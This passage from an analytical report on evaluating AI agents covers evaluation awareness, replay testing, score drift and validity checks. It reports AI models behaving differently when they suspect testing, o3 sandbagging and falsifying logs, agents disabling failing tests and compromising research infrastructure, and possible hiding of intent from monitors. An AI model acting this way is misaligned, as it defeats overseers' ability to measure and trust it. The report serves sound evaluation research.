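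This is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.2 comparison. WildChat is a substitute for Beam's live traffic, and some of its users were themselves trying to test a model. Reflection AI measured only the model's remarks about being tested, and it warns that a lack of remarks isn't evidence that the model was unaware. In separate audits of Beam's behavior, the company discarded transcripts that a grader judged to show evaluation awareness. That may remove the obvious cases, but it keeps any transcript in which the model recognized the test without saying so.

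Even a large fall in metagaming is hard to interpret. In a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped expressing its reasoning about oversight.

### Does ongoing evaluation avoid the problem?

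The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fixed tests mislead because a model can recognize them and behave differently.
2. In ordinary use, a model has no reason to behave as if someone were evaluating it.
3. Replays and embedded tasks look like ordinary use to the model.
4. Therefore, ongoing evaluation measures how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

There is good evidence that models can recognize many fixed tests. How much this changes their behavior varies between models and tests, and the effect differs between capability and propensity.

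A model may have reason to suspect evaluation even in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 classified about one real conversation in 19 as an evaluation, and a model might suspect that someone is monitoring all of them. OpenAI manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of recent internal coding conversations and 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are low, but they include only reasoning that the models expressed.

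A model's suspicion that it is being monitored often doesn't matter for live logs. If the model behaves well because of it, users still get the good behavior, and the log records it correctly. The suspicion matters when the company uses the log to predict how the model will behave under different supervision. As OpenAI points out, a model that behaves well because it believes someone is watching may misbehave when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is.

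Overnight repairs would involve such a change. Suppose the agent disables a failing test in 0.5% of sessions that contain signs of human supervision and in 4% of sessions that don't. If 90% of daytime sessions contain such signs, the daytime rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%

If only 40% of night sessions contain them, the rate is

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.6%

The daytime log would be accurate for the day but underestimate the problem at night by a factor of three. The company could check this by running some repairs overnight in a copy of the project and having programmers review every change in the morning.

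The premise that replays look like ordinary use is reasonably well supported for chat, but less certain when the old and new models differ. Li and colleagues had six models write and judge real-use transcripts, and every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. When the judges replaced up to nine of the last messages in each conversation, the original writer still explained between 8.4% and 11.3%. A new model may therefore respond to traces of the old one even when several recent replies are its own.

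Replays with realistic messages can also have unrealistic tool responses. In OpenAI's coding replays, simulated tool responses were easy to tell from real ones until the simulator had extra aids. The 5.1% detection rate for chat replays doesn't measure how often an agent would notice an odd tool response during a long task.

Checking the forecast against real use after release is a better safeguard than a low detection rate. If the model behaves differently in replays for any reason, its actual rate of misbehavior should differ from the forecast. This check works even if the model never reveals what it has recognized. It won't show how the model would behave under different supervision.

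Embedded tasks are the least certain case, because neither Williams and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested them. A planted bug may stand out if its report is unusually complete or the surrounding code is too tidy. The company could mix planted bugs with ordinary ones, ask a model to classify them and calculate the AUROC. With 100 of each, a model that was guessing would usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58. A score of 0.8 would show that the planted bugs were recognizable, but not that the agent had treated them differently.

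Real surroundings don't guarantee that a model will treat a task as real, either. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models over 122 runs on simulated computer networks. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the institute could not yet tell whether the agents involved knew they were affecting the real world or believed they were still in a fictional scenario.

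Reflection AI is trying to avoid artificial scenarios by having Beam run a real vending business in its New York office with Andon Labs, which evaluates autonomous AI systems. The evaluators will count attempted actions as well as completed ones, because spending caps and human approvals will block some attempts. There are no results yet. The customers and money are real, but a shop run by an AI for the employees of an AI company might still look like an experiment to Beam.

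### Effects on capability scores

A capability score can still be valid when the model recognizes the test, as long as it tries its best. A coding agent that knows it is working on a benchmark still has to repair the bug. Awareness becomes a problem when the model holds back or uses what it knows about the test to get a better score.

Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, can greatly lower a model's scores. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. It answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when told to underperform. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding answers it could identify as correct. Adding a statement about deployment to the prompt restored 83% of the lost accuracy. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag on request, but not how often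 one would do so unprompted.

OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose without being told to. In one test, the model learned that a high score would have an unwanted consequence, such as blocking its deployment. According to OpenAI, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples late in capability training to 10.8% in the released model. Ordinary coding tests don't mention such consequences, so this rate probably doesn't apply to them.

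Knowing that a task is an evaluation can also raise a model's score. Li and colleagues note that a model may exploit this knowledge to cheat. Reasoning about hidden tests, which may be part of the metagaming in SWE-Bench, could help an agent guess a function name missing from the bug report, raising its score without improving its debugging.

If an agent fixes an unfamiliar bug without cheating, that is good evidence that it can fix such bugs, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure is harder to interpret if the agent had a reason to hold back. Ongoing evaluation can help by showing successes in ordinary work that did not appear in the test. However, it helps less with measuring capability than with measuring propensity, because most evaluators of capability want to know the best an agent can do.

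### Effects on propensity scores

Any change in behavior during a test affects a propensity score directly, and the direction of that change isn't always obvious. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%.

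These two statements should not have had such similar effects if models simply behaved better whenever they expected a test. Perhaps both made the consequences of a bad answer more noticeable. An explicit statement also differs from a model's own suspicion, so the experiment can't show exactly how awareness affects behavior in an unlabeled test.

Averages can also hide large effects on particular models. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. The results also depended on the grading method. A language-model grader found 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and framing, while a keyword search of the same kind of responses found only one.

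In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of tasks that were identical except for whether the situation was real or hypothetical. It clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. But its compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the drop in refusals was offset by a rise in ambiguous answers. An evaluator who measured only refusals would have overstated the change in risk.

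Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, but also a study in which adding or removing such remarks in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different types of remarks about evaluation affect behavior differently. Evaluators should therefore report each type separately, because a fall in the total could hide a rise in the type that matters.

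Ongoing evaluation could have a considerable advantage for measuring propensity. If the company wants to know how often its agent asks before deleting files, it can measure this from a log of ordinary work without constructing a test. Rare situations may still require an artificial scenario, but a good result is weaker evidence if the agent could easily have recognized that the scenario was artificial.

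### Why students are a poor comparison

Stealth assessment hides the test from students for a different reason. Rahimi and colleagues want to avoid interrupting the learner, and an unobtrusive assessment might also reduce anxiety. A student who gets nervous in exams may unintentionally do worse than usual, so a game could give a better estimate of their ability, even if they know it is also an assessment.

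An AI agent might behave strategically, holding back on a dangerous task or following a rule only when it expects someone to check. Students can behave strategically too, but they have little reason to hide their ability from a game that uses its estimates to choose a hint. The agreement between Physics Playground's estimates and outside physics tests is therefore encouraging for low-stakes assessment of students, but it can't show that embedded tasks would reveal how an AI system behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

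## Keeping results comparable as models, users and graders change

The company's first estimate will go out of date. Suppose its agent fixed 80% of incoming bugs in March and 75% in September. In between, the developer released a new model, programmers began giving the agent different bugs, and someone replaced the grader. The company needs to know whether the agent got worse or the drop came from the different bugs or the new grader.

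### Construct drift and real change

*Construct drift* is a change over time in what a score reflects while the score keeps its name. Some writers use the term only when people change their idea of the quality being measured, and others use it for any growing mismatch between a score and that quality. A related term in machine learning is *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Another, from educational testing, is *item parameter drift*, which means that a question has become easier or harder relative to the others.

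A real change in capability is a change in what the agent can do under the same conditions. If a new model finds faults that the old one missed, the higher success rate reflects better capability. The rate will also rise if programmers start attaching a failing test to every bug report, but that increase partly reflects the programmers' work. Capability and conditions can change in the same month, and their effects can cancel out, so a steady score doesn't prove that nothing changed.

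Psychometricians call the condition for a fair comparison *measurement invariance*. Two agents of equal ability should have the same chance of each score, whenever the evaluator measures them:

P(score | ability, month) = P(score | ability)

If scores rise in a straight line with ability, the relationship is

score = τ + λθ + error

Here θ is ability, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, and τ is the score when θ is zero. A grader who becomes 5 points more lenient with everyone raises τ by 5. The company can still compare two agents from the same month, but comparisons with months before the change are off by 5 points. If the grader stops distinguishing adequate repairs from excellent ones, λ falls, and the same difference in ability between two agents produces a smaller gap in their scores than before.

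Psychometricians can test for invariance statistically because they have many test-takers. A company with one or two agents doesn't have enough data for that, so it has to check each possible cause of drift directly.

### When the total falls although the agent improved

The total success rate can mislead even if each bug's difficulty and the grader stay exactly the same. Here are the company's two months in more detail:

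| Kind of bug | Share in March | Success in March | Share in September | Success in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| **All** | **100%** | **80%** | **100%** | **75%** |

The totals are

March: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

September: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75

The agent improved on both kinds of bug. Its overall success rate fell because programmers gave it more hard bugs, perhaps because they had come to trust it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

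Reweighting September's results to March's mix of work gives 87%, so the agent improved by 7 points on the work it used to receive, and the change in mix lowered its score by 12. On September's mix, the March agent would have scored 65%, which makes the improvement 10 points and the loss from the mix 15. Both calculations are correct, and the company should use the mix of work that its decision is about.

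The calculation also assumes that "hard" meant the same thing in both months. If programmers didn't give the agent their hardest bugs until the summer, September's hard bugs were harder than March's, and the agent improved by more than 15 points on bugs of similar difficulty. To check, the company could mix bugs from both months, remove the dates and have the same people rate their difficulty.

### Five causes and a test for each

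A changed mix is one of five common causes of a moving score. The company can test for each by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed:

| What changed | Test |
|---|---|
| The model version | Give both versions the same bugs, with the same harness and grader |
| The instructions or tools | Run one model on the same bugs with the old and new setup |
| The users or tasks | Run one model and harness on a sample of old bugs and a sample of new ones |
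| The grader | Have both graders score the same sessions |
| The idea of competent work | Have the same reviewers judge the same repairs by the old and new standards |

When a new model version comes out, the company could assign a random tenth of incoming bugs to the old version for a month. The old version will fail at some repairs that the new one might have got right, and this method works only while the developer still offers the old version.

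Operators sometimes change a deployed system without giving it a new version number. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that operators have to fix compliance problems in a live system faster than they could retrain the model. A company that records only the model's name would miss a quick fix to the system's instructions or filters, so it should save the full setup with each session.

Users and tasks can change quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Part of that rise may come from heavier use, since someone who makes more requests is more likely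 to make at least one that long. Still, a success rate for all Codex users in June covers a very different group of people from a success rate measured in January.

Freezing a grader, as Williams and colleagues did with their grading instructions, keeps it from changing, but a frozen grader can still become less accurate when the model it grades changes. Their graders, like the monitor that compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to hide their intent. The company therefore needs fresh human labels for each new model, even if it doesn't change the grader.

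A change in what counts as competent work is different because the company may want the score to change. In March, it might have counted any repair that passed the tests, but by September it might also require the repair to be secure and easy to maintain. If half of the repairs that pass the tests also meet the new requirements, an agent's success rate would drop from 80% to 40% with no change in its work. The new standard may well be better, but it measures more than the old one did. The company should give the new score a new name and report both scores for a while.

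### How much rates vary while one model is in use

Before-and-after comparisons usually assume that a score is fairly stable until a new model is deployed. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption for the 20 kinds of misbehavior in their study of ChatGPT replays. They compared how much the rate of each kind varied during one model's deployment with how much it changed between adjacent deployments, leaving out weeks with unusually little data.

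The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments, so a typical kind of misbehavior could vary more between two weeks with the same model than between two successive models. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

Some of the variation within a deployment came from OpenAI rather than users. The company updated the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Williams and colleagues regard these updates as a confounder, because the same model under new instructions is a somewhat different system.

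Chance probably contributed too. The study's 1.3 million conversations, if evenly spread, come to around 40,000 a week. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about four times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance. An average over a whole deployment is much steadier than a weekly rate, so noise would make the variation within deployments look larger relative to the differences between them.

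The finding is therefore weak evidence about how much users' behavior changes, but a good reason to distrust comparing the week before a release with the week after. The company should compare several weeks on each side, or use the random assignment described above, which exposes both versions to the same changes in users and instructions.

### Linking old results to new ones

The company can't always run the ideal test, because an old model or grader may no longer be available. It has four ways to keep a series comparable anyway.

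**Repeated anchor tasks.** An *anchor task* is one the evaluator repeats unchanged, so that a different result can't come from a different task. The company might keep 100 old bugs, with their code and tests, and run each new version of the agent on them. If the success rate in the log falls while the success rate on the anchors rises, the most likely explanation is that incoming bugs have become harder.

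The main work is building the set and keeping old software environments running. Scores on small sets are also noisy. In Liu and Han's experiment with coding agents, rerunning an agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, the score on 100 anchor tasks could move by about 7 points between runs by chance, so the company should run each task several times.

Anchor tasks also lose their value if they leak into training. According to OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release in August 2024, before its fixes and problem texts began to leak. Training may also inflate a model's score without leaked answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the published descriptions of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are enough for a developer to train on similar ones, by generating synthetic examples or hiring a data vendor.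 It notes that only about 14 tasks cover the range from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most of those are in cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering. The post shows that such training would be easy, but it doesn't show that any developer did it to raise its score.

Private anchors can leak as well. Each run sends the bug to the model's developer, which may train on it if the contract allows. The company could check for this by adding fresh bugs every few months and running the old and new agents on both sets. Suppose the old agent fixes 60% of each set, and the new agent fixes 80% of the old anchors but only 65% of the fresh ones. The new agent's extra 15 points on the old anchors probably come from leakage.

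Replacing anchors breaks the series of results, but the evaluator can repair it by running earlier models on the new set. METR (2026) did this when it expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of many models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the growth trend looked somewhat different. If METR had compared new models on the new tasks with old models on the old tasks, it would have mixed the effect of changing the tasks with real progress.

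**Regrading old logs.** When the company changes its grader, it can have the new one score the old sessions too. If the grader is a language model, this takes only computing time, and a random sample of old sessions is usually enough. Regrading fails if the old logs lack something the new grader needs, such as a list of the web pages the agent opened, or if the company has deleted them for privacy reasons. Even when the same grader scores both periods, it may make more mistakes on the older model's sessions, so people need to label some sessions from each period to check.

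**Running two graders in parallel.** The company can instead keep both graders running for a month and measure how their pass rates differ. Suppose both score the same 1,000 independent sessions, and the old grader passes 80% while the new one passes 76%. If the new grader failed 60 sessions that the old one passed and passed 20 that the old one failed, the 4-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The company could then subtract 4 points from its older results to make them roughly comparable.

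This doubles the cost of grading for the month. It's worthwhile when the old grader will soon be unavailable, for example because its developer is retiring the model or an experienced reviewer is leaving. The correction can fail if the difference between the graders isn't constant. The new grader might be stricter only about hard bugs, so a correction from a month with few hard bugs would be too small for a month with many. The company should calculate the difference separately for each kind of bug.

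**Discounting old evidence.** The company can also give recent sessions more weight than older ones. A common method halves the weight of a session after a fixed period, the *half-life*. With a short half-life, the estimate catches up quickly with changes but is less precise. If the agent receives 100 independent bugs a month and succeeds on about 80%, the trade-off looks like this:

| Half-life | Effective number of bugs | 95% margin of error | Time to register half of a sudden change |
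|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 300 | 4.5 points | 1 month |
| 3 months | about 870 | 2.7 points | 3 months |

Discounting takes little work and needs no new tasks or labels. It helps the estimate follow the score but can't show why the score moved. If the grader becomes more lenient, the discounted estimate will rise just as it would after a real improvement. When the company knows the date of a change, such as a new model release, it's better to start a new estimate on that date than to discount the old evidence gradually.

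### OpenAI's research tasks

Most of these problems arise in a prominent series of results on AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often its coding agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October, unaided completion of two-to-four-hour tasks doubled:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
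|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents worked on tasks that researchers chose to delegate rather than on a fixed set, so the 46% is a share of delegated work, not of all research work at OpenAI.

OpenAI's September report describes an earlier version of the scoring, in which an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI excluded tasks whose actual outcome the agent could not determine, which could greatly affect the results. For example, if 40% of outcomes were uncertain and half of the rest were successes, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. EconoTimes reports that the November comparison used an updated method. The exclusions may therefore have changed, so the September and November figures do not belong in one series.

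OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise in the completion rate. The rate could therefore have risen without an equally large gain in capability.

One possible explanation for the reported increase is a shift toward easier types of work. Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contained only two types of work, monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, and writing code to serve models, with a 25% success rate, and neither rate ever changed. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39%, overall success would rise from 25% to 46%, nearly the whole reported increase. This is only an illustration, because real work includes many other types and the two rates cover tasks of every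 length. But the September report lists monitoring among the kinds of delegated work that grew notably between January and August.

Results can also change because researchers step in more or less often. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. According to The Rundown AI, by October more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once, which leaves less time to watch each one. Suppose an agent would finish half of its tasks if left alone. If researchers stepped in on a random half of its tasks, it would finish 25% of all its tasks without help. If they stepped in on only a tenth, that figure would be 45%, even though the agent had not changed.

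The researchers and their working conditions changed too. Staff shifted into safety work, and OpenAI's measure of effort on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, as EconoTimes reports. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI briefly shut down a service used for training and brought it back with extra restrictions. Its teams then had to rearrange their work, which could have made agents' tasks harder or led researchers to delegate different ones.

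Other changes would make the reported rise too small. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another. If October's tasks were harder than earlier tasks of the same length, the agents improved by more than the reported rise.

An error in the time estimates is less likely to explain the whole rise. If the October estimates were double the true times, tasks labeled four to eight hours would really have taken two to four. Their success rate was 35%, still well above the 23% for tasks of that length in March.

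*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also provides outside evidence that models improved, based on METR's evaluations of public models, though it adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the rise at OpenAI is therefore almost certainly real, but the published totals don't show how much.

The most direct way to find out would be to fill in the two missing cells of this table:

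| | March tasks | October tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **March agent** | 23% | ? |
| **October agent** | ? | 46% |

If the March agent also completed about 46% of the October tasks, the tasks had become easier for agents. If it completed about 23% of them, and the October agent completed about 46% of the March tasks, the agents had improved. OpenAI already has much of what it needs to run this comparison, because it replays internal coding sessions in copies of the code from the time. It would have to run each task from the original request with no human help, score every run with the same grader, and make sure the October model hadn't been trained on the March solutions.

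Another check would need no new runs. OpenAI could publish the number of tasks, the success rate, and the shares of tasks that involved an intervention or had an uncertain outcome, for each type of work in both months. Anyone could then reweight October's results to match March's mix of work. If the rate stayed near 46%, a shift between types of work could not be the main explanation, although researchers might still have picked easier tasks within each type.

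## Checking the estimates against independent measures

Anchor tasks and regrading can keep the company's scores comparable from March to September, but comparable scores can still measure the wrong thing. An estimate of the agent's repair skill might partly reflect how carefully its users write bug reports. To find out, the company has to compare the estimate with evidence it didn't use to make the estimate.

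### Three kinds of evidence

*Convergent validity* is agreement between independent measures of the same construct. If researchers estimate from the logs that one agent repairs bugs better than another, that agent should also do better when outside experts give both agents new bugs. Researchers usually report the agreement as a correlation, r. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16%.

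A measure should also correlate less with measures of other constructs, which is called *discriminant validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both conditions to language models, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 benchmarks. The second condition matters a great deal for AI because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If a debugging score correlates at 0.8 with both an expert's debugging test and a history quiz, the score may only reflect how new each model is.

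*Predictive validity* is how well a measure predicts a later outcome, such as the share of next month's overnight repairs that hold up. Evidence of this kind is closest to what the company needs to know, but it takes longer to collect.

### What stealth assessment has found

The main test of Physics Playground is *Maximizing learning without sacrificing the fun* (Shute, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed data from 263 students in grades 9 to 11 at one school in the southeastern United States. Of these, 199 played the game for about four hours over six class sessions, and 64 were a control group that didn't play. Everyone took an 18-question multiple-choice physics test before and after.

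The game's estimate of overall physics understanding correlated at 0.36 with scores on the test given before play and 0.40 with scores on the test given afterward. With 199 players, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.23 to 0.48 and 0.28 to 0.51. Correlations for the four main areas of physics were lower, from 0.14 for torque on the first test to 0.35 for energy on the second, partly because each of those test scores came from only a few questions.

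The tests weren't fully independent of the game. The research team developed them with two physics experts, and the questions used images or video from the game. Players might have found the second test easier because they knew the game. This probably didn't raise the correlation much, because the first test gave almost the same result before anyone had played.

The first test, 18 questions answered before the game, predicted scores on the second test much better than four hours of logged play did. The study's regression results imply that the two tests correlated at about 0.70, and that adding the game's estimate to the first test would raise the explained variation in second-test scores from about 48% to 51%. The first test had the advantage of sharing the second's format, but a school that wanted to predict test scores would have gained little from the game.

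The evidence for the creativity estimates is weaker. Rahimi and Shute describe a study of 167 eighth and ninth graders in Florida who all played the same version of the game for about four hours. The game estimated creativity from signs such as how many objects a student drew and how far the ball's path differed from the expected one. In a separate test, students listed uses for three common objects, such as a rubber band, with one minute for each. The game's estimate correlated at 0.18 with both the number of uses and their originality, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in each. Rahimi and colleagues report correlations of 0.18 to 0.23 across the outside measures of creativity.

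The same estimate was considerably better at predicting how many levels a student solved, but both numbers came from the same game logs. A student who played more energetically might have drawn more objects and solved more levels without being more creative.

Other studies that Rahimi and colleagues cite have reported higher agreement, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.67. In *Assessing Implicit Computational Thinking in Zoombinis Puzzle Gameplay* (2021), Rowe, Almeda and colleagues used data mining to build detectors of computational thinking from play in a puzzle game, and found that the detectors' results were significantly related to outside measures. This is some evidence that indicators found in data can also pass a convergent test.

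A review by Rahimi and Shute found 93 studies of stealth assessment published from 2004 to 2022. They had coded 60 of them when they reported their results:

| Evidence of validity | Studies |
|---|---|
| Correlation with an outside measure | 24 |
| Another method, such as predicting a later test or checking classifications | 18 |
| None specified | 18 |

Assessments with validation studies didn't necessarily do well in them, and the review didn't pool the correlations. The editors of a special journal issue on the method later counted 170 studies, which shows that interest has grown, but they also say that most implementations are still research prototypes. Over two decades, researchers have often tested whether the estimates agree with other measures, but there is much less experience of relying on them outside research.

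### Games in general

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, cover games more broadly. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 807 correlations from 52 samples, with more than 6,100 adults. The average correlation between game performance and a conventional ability test was 0.30, or 0.45 when corrected for measurement error. Individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.75.

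Games intended to measure cognitive ability did not do significantly better than games with other purposes (p = 0.10). This is some evidence against the idea that design matters, but the researchers coded only each game's purpose, and few of the games meant as ability tests were based on an explicit theory connecting each task to an ability. One that was, a set of minigames, had a relationship of 0.97 with general mental ability in a statistical model that separates ability from measurement error. But commercial games for the iPad and Wii U reached 0.79 in a similar analysis, so games can get a high figure without such a theory.

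The choice of outside test also matters. Correlations averaged 0.39 when researchers combined several ability tests and 0.28 when they used only one. Among games meant to measure ability, agreement was higher with computerized tests (0.38) than with paper ones (0.29), so some of the agreement may come from skill with computers. The researchers also cite a game designed to measure conscientiousness that predicted cognitive ability better than it predicted conscientiousness, a clear failure of discriminant validity.

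Evidence about later outcomes is scarce. The meta-analysis cites one game whose scores correlated at 0.29 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and says it's unclear whether games add anything to the selection tests employers already have.

For personality, Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025), in *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, pooled 18 studies from 13 articles and reported an average correlation of 0.516 with questionnaires. Their plot labels that number as Fisher's z, a transformed correlation that statisticians use for averaging, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.47. Results ranged from 0.10 to 0.80 across studies, and they attributed about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance.

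The argument for using these games is that people describe themselves inaccurately, so agreement with a questionnaire is an odd goal for them. Fadillah and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of validation can be circular. Average agreement was higher for questionnaires and similar tests with added game elements than for full games. We would expect this if a shared format raises agreement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

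Both meta-analyses cover more kinds of games than stealth assessments built with ECD. The one on cognitive ability includes commercial games not designed for assessment, and the one on personality includes questionnaires with game elements added. Their results therefore don't show how well ECD works, but they provide a rough baseline. Physics Playground's correlations with physics tests are slightly above the average for games and ability tests, and its correlations for creativity are well below that average. The ages, constructs and tests differ too much for this to count against ECD, but the comparison provides no evidence that the full method produces much closer agreement.

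### Do games measure something deeper?

Rahimi and colleagues don't regard modest correlations as a problem. They argue that stealth assessment examines knowledge and skills more deeply than a multiple-choice test, because it records how a student works as well as the result. On this view, a small but significant correlation is an encouraging sign of validity.

There is a simpler reason to expect modest correlations, which is that neither measure is perfectly reliable. Random error in either one lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

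corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the game has a reliability of 0.7 and the physics test 0.8, the correlation of 0.36 becomes

0.36 / √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.48

The 0.8 is realistic, since Shute and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.82 for their two tests. The 0.7 is an assumption, and the result depends on it:

| Reliability of the game's estimate | Corrected correlation |
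|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 |

Random error could explain the whole gap only if the game's reliability were about 0.16, which would make its estimates nearly useless for individual students. If the reliability is reasonably high, the game and the test must be measuring substantially different things.

The correction can also be too large. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it produced impossible correlations above 1 in seven cases, all with very low reported reliabilities. The corrected correlation also estimates how closely the underlying qualities are related, but a teacher or a company has to use the actual scores, which contain errors.

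So the game probably does measure something the physics test doesn't. That could be a deeper understanding of physics or skill at drawing levers with a mouse, and the correlation of 0.36 is equally compatible with both. The "deeper level" defense is a weak argument for validity, because it takes a low correlation as a sign of depth when a high one would have counted as agreement. Rahimi and Shute also apply it inconsistently, since they treat very small correlations as a fault and advise designers to add tasks, replace poor observables and adjust the statistical model.

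A third measure that requires the supposed deeper understanding would provide better evidence. For example, students could build a working lever or pendulum from real materials, scored by judges who haven't seen their other results. Suppose the game's estimate correlated with scores on that task at 0.50 and the written test at 0.35. Adding the game to the test would then raise the explained variation in task scores from 12% to 28%, which would be good evidence that the game is a richer measure. If the game correlated at only 0.18 and the test at 0.50, the game would add nothing to the test's prediction.

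Researchers could also teach some students physics and give others extra practice with the game's controls. If the estimate measures knowledge of physics, the lessons should raise it more than the practice does. Researchers could also check whether the estimate correlates more strongly with knowledge of physics than with experience of video games.

When a coding agent's log-based score disagrees with its benchmark score, the log may capture skills that the benchmark misses, such as working with an unclear request, or it may reflect the patience of the agent's users. Testing the agent on new bugs with unclear reports and no user involved would help distinguish between these explanations.

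### AgentPulse

The AI system closest to a validated ongoing evaluation of many agents is probably *AgentPulse*, from April 2026. It scores 50 agents from 18 public signals, grouped into four factors:

| Factor | Weight | Examples of signals |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance | 35% | Published scores on SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks |
| Adoption | 25% | GitHub stars, package downloads, installs in the VS Code editor |
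| Community sentiment | 20% | Tone of posts on Reddit, Hacker News, Bluesky and other sites |
| Ecosystem health | 20% | Number of contributors, issues closed, time since last update |

The system uses these signals to track changes in a product's reputation and popularity, but none of them is a log of an agent at work. The researchers set the weights by judgment. An agent with no published benchmark gets a neutral 0.5 on the benchmark factor, and one with no public code or downloads gets zero for adoption.

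To test the scores, the researchers used only the benchmark and sentiment factors to predict signs of adoption, because the other two factors contain GitHub data. Among the 35 agents with public code repositories, these two factors' combined score had a rank correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars, 0.49 with the number of questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow, and 0.44 with VS Code installs. Only 11 of the 35 agents had any installs, so the researchers treat that correlation as illustrative.

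Leaving out the overlapping factors was sensible, but it didn't remove all the overlap. The sentiment factor still includes posts from GitHub Discussions and Stack Overflow, though these made up about 5% of the texts collected, which is probably too little to explain the result. A bigger problem is that fame can affect both sides of the comparison. A well-known agent attracts stars and questions, and its developer may also be more likely to publish benchmark scores.

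The result also depends on which agents are included. Across all 50, benchmark performance was almost unrelated to the adoption factor (0.05), and sentiment had a slight negative correlation with it (−0.29). Some of this comes from giving closed products zero for adoption. On the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores, the full AgentPulse ranking correlated at only 0.25 with the benchmark ranking, and 9 of the 11 moved by at least two places. OpenAI Codex fell from second to fourth because the system could not detect any adoption of it, and the researchers say the drop does not reflect the agent's quality.

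Even a perfect correlation with stars would show only that AgentPulse measures popularity, not competence. The correlation also isn't a forecast in the usual sense, because stars accumulate over a product's whole life and many may be older than the benchmark scores meant to predict them. The paper suggests a stronger test, a survey of which agents developers prefer that uses none of the 18 signals. Even then, a claim about how well agents fix bugs should be checked against whether they fix them.

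### Designing a sound validation study

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes ranking agent setups by predictive validity instead of average score. Predictive validity here means the correlation between rank on the tasks already used and rank on tasks held back. This is a good principle, but a high correlation may not extend to real work if the held-back tasks come from the same benchmark and use the same grader.

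For the bug-fixing claim, a study could extend the design suggested for replays from one new agent to many:

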